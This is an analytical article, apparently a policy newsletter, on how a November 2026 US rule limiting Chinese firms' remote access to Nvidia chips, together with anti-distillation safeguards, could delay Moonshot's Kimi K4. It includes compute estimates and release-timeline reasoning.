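Constantin points out that Moonshot is especially exposed to the rule because it rents compute abroad to train its models. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development. Moonshot hasn't published a list of its providers or said how many chips it rents from each, so outsiders can't work out how much compute it could lose.

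Some of this compute is likely in Malaysia. In *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, Parekh (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Malaysia is one of the five countries that now need licences for new chips, so operators there face both parts of the rule.

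K3's success may have helped bring about the rule. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after K3 had drawn attention to this gap in the export controls. BIS issued the rule three months later.

### Did Moonshot use banned chips in Thailand?

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 and alleged that some of its compute was illegal. He wrote that the company "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and had probably done so to train its models, according to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms.

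Acquiring a server and accessing one are legally quite different, though Kratsios treated both as violations. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, the seller probably broke export rules that were already in force. If it only rented time on servers that a Thai company had lawfully imported, BIS advice from 2009 and 2014 suggests that the rental was allowed.

The government now also seems to be claiming that some of the earlier rentals were illegal. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If the government's view prevails, a data centre that rented chips to Moonshot in the summer could have broken the law even if it stopped in November, which gives operators another reason to avoid the company.

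Nvidia does not appear to have said publicly whether Moonshot had GB300s. Stan's article reports only a general response from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it. Nvidia may not know who was using the servers, since a chipmaker doesn't normally see what its customers' tenants do. The company also has a commercial interest in selling more chips in Asia.

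Kratsios did not publish evidence for the allegation, and his use of "likely" suggests he was inferring what Moonshot used the chips for. But the claim that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips outside China is consistent with The Information's report about K3. It is harder to tell whether those chips were in Thailand and whether Moonshot got them illegally.

### Looking for chips in Europe and China

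Reuters' sources say Moonshot is now looking harder for compute to rent in Europe and intends to ask Chinese manufacturers for chips. Neither option would easily replace thousands of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

The new licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply to European data centres, so they can get chips more easily than competitors in Malaysia or Thailand. But the limit on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide. It also covers chips a data centre already has, if the operator starts using them to give Chinese customers more compute than the limit allows. A French operator that had been renting 3,000 H100s to a European bank couldn't simply rent them to Moonshot instead.

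The 90-day grace period wouldn't help that operator either, because it covers only data centres that were already serving Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. In Europe, Moonshot may therefore get mainly small clusters, unless it signed larger deals before 19 November or finds operators willing to take the risk. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and possible penalties under the rule include import restrictions.

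The rule would not directly apply to Moonshot's compute if the company used Chinese chips. But a developer that has trained on Nvidia chips has to adapt its software to a different design, check that calculations still give the right results, and learn to recover when chips fail. Moonshot would also compete with larger Chinese companies for supply. It is still only planning to approach the chipmakers, so it is probably at an early stage.

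Moonshot might also rent Nvidia chips inside China. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is around a million chips. The K4 in the table would need less than 2% of them for three months. But Moonshot would have difficulty getting access, because other companies already own and use these chips, many of which presumably reached China illegally.

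Z.AI is further along in moving to Chinese hardware. It has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. It has been on the US government's Entity List since January 2025, so it has had much longer to prepare for losing American technology.

Yet Z.AI's next large model, GLM-5.5, also missed its November target. It has about 3 trillion parameters, and Z.AI released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, to fill the gap. Cornelißen reports that Z.AI now hopes to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect too late in November to be the main reason for the missed target. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed the delay on safeguards against distillation.

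People familiar with Z.AI's plans expect a further delay to GLM-5.5, which suggests that the company still relies on chips abroad. If it could train the model entirely in its own data centre, the chip rule shouldn't affect the release much. Moonshot, which has no comparable data centre, would presumably find the rule harder to cope with.

### Losing a teacher model takes more chips

The chip rule and the safeguards against distillation each make the other harder for Moonshot to cope with. When Moonshot collects answers from a closed model such as Gemini, Google's chips generate them. If Moonshot can't get those answers, it has to produce equally good training data on its own chips.

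Suppose Moonshot wants 46 billion tokens of correct solutions to hard problems, the amount in 23 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. If Kimi solves these problems once in 20 attempts, it has to generate 920 billion tokens to get them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is about 1.9 × 10²³ operations.

Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training on it. At 10% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 30 days to generate all the attempts. Training Kimi on the 46 billion tokens from correct attempts would take the same chips about one day. If a teacher model supplied the answers, Moonshot would need its own chips only for that day of training and for checking the answers.

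The compute that a teacher model saves depends on how hard the problems are for Kimi. If Kimi could already solve half of them, writing the solutions itself would take three days instead of 30. A teacher saves the most on problems Kimi usually gets wrong, which are also the ones most likely to improve it.

Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that extra reinforcement learning could make up for much of what Moonshot loses to better safeguards, but the new rule makes it harder for Moonshot to rent the chips it would need for that training.

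Some of the safeguards may also lead Moonshot to waste compute by training on poor data. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that since September OpenAI and Anthropic have been giving worse answers to suspicious requests or redirecting them to weaker models.

In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that Chinese models could fall nine months behind American ones, instead of three to six, if US companies stopped distillation completely. This estimate, which Cornelißen also takes from The Information, came before the chip rule. A compute shortage could widen the gap further, but the two effects would overlap, so they can't be added together.

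### When could Kimi K4 arrive?

According to Reuters' sources, if Moonshot lost its overseas compute entirely, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027.

The six-month figure fits Moonshot's record. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due in January 2027. If a complete cutoff stretched the gap to twelve months or more, as the sources estimated, K4 would arrive in July 2027 at the earliest.

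Moonshot could lose all its overseas compute, but this is not certain. The rule allows small rentals everywhere and larger ones with a licence, but the sellers' reported ban on any Chinese tenants would bring Moonshot closer to a complete cutoff. If it keeps some of its overseas compute, the delay should be shorter, but none of the sources appears to have estimated by how much.

The estimated six-month delay may also not fit the rule's timing. To release K4 in January, Moonshot would probably have needed to finish most of the pretraining by late November, and its existing providers could legally keep serving it until mid-February. On that schedule, the rule alone would have little effect on the release. A six-month delay makes sense only if much of K4's training remained when the rule took effect, or if providers are likely to drop Moonshot well before the deadline. In the first case, K4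 may already have been behind schedule, perhaps because of the safeguards against distillation.

Moonshot could reduce the delay by making K4 smaller than planned, or by moving chips from serving paying customers to training. The second option would hurt its revenue just as it prepares to list its shares. Its proposed deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google could help, because those companies would run Kimi for customers on their own chips. But the rule covers compute provided "to or for" Chinese companies, and lawyers might disagree about whether that includes compute used by a cloud company that shares its Kimi revenue with Moonshot.

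Moonshot could also release another update to K3 while K4 is delayed. It went from K3 to K3.1 Pro in about three months through post-training, without pretraining a new model. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best US models on 3 December. Without an update, Kimi would be more than ten months behind by mid-July.
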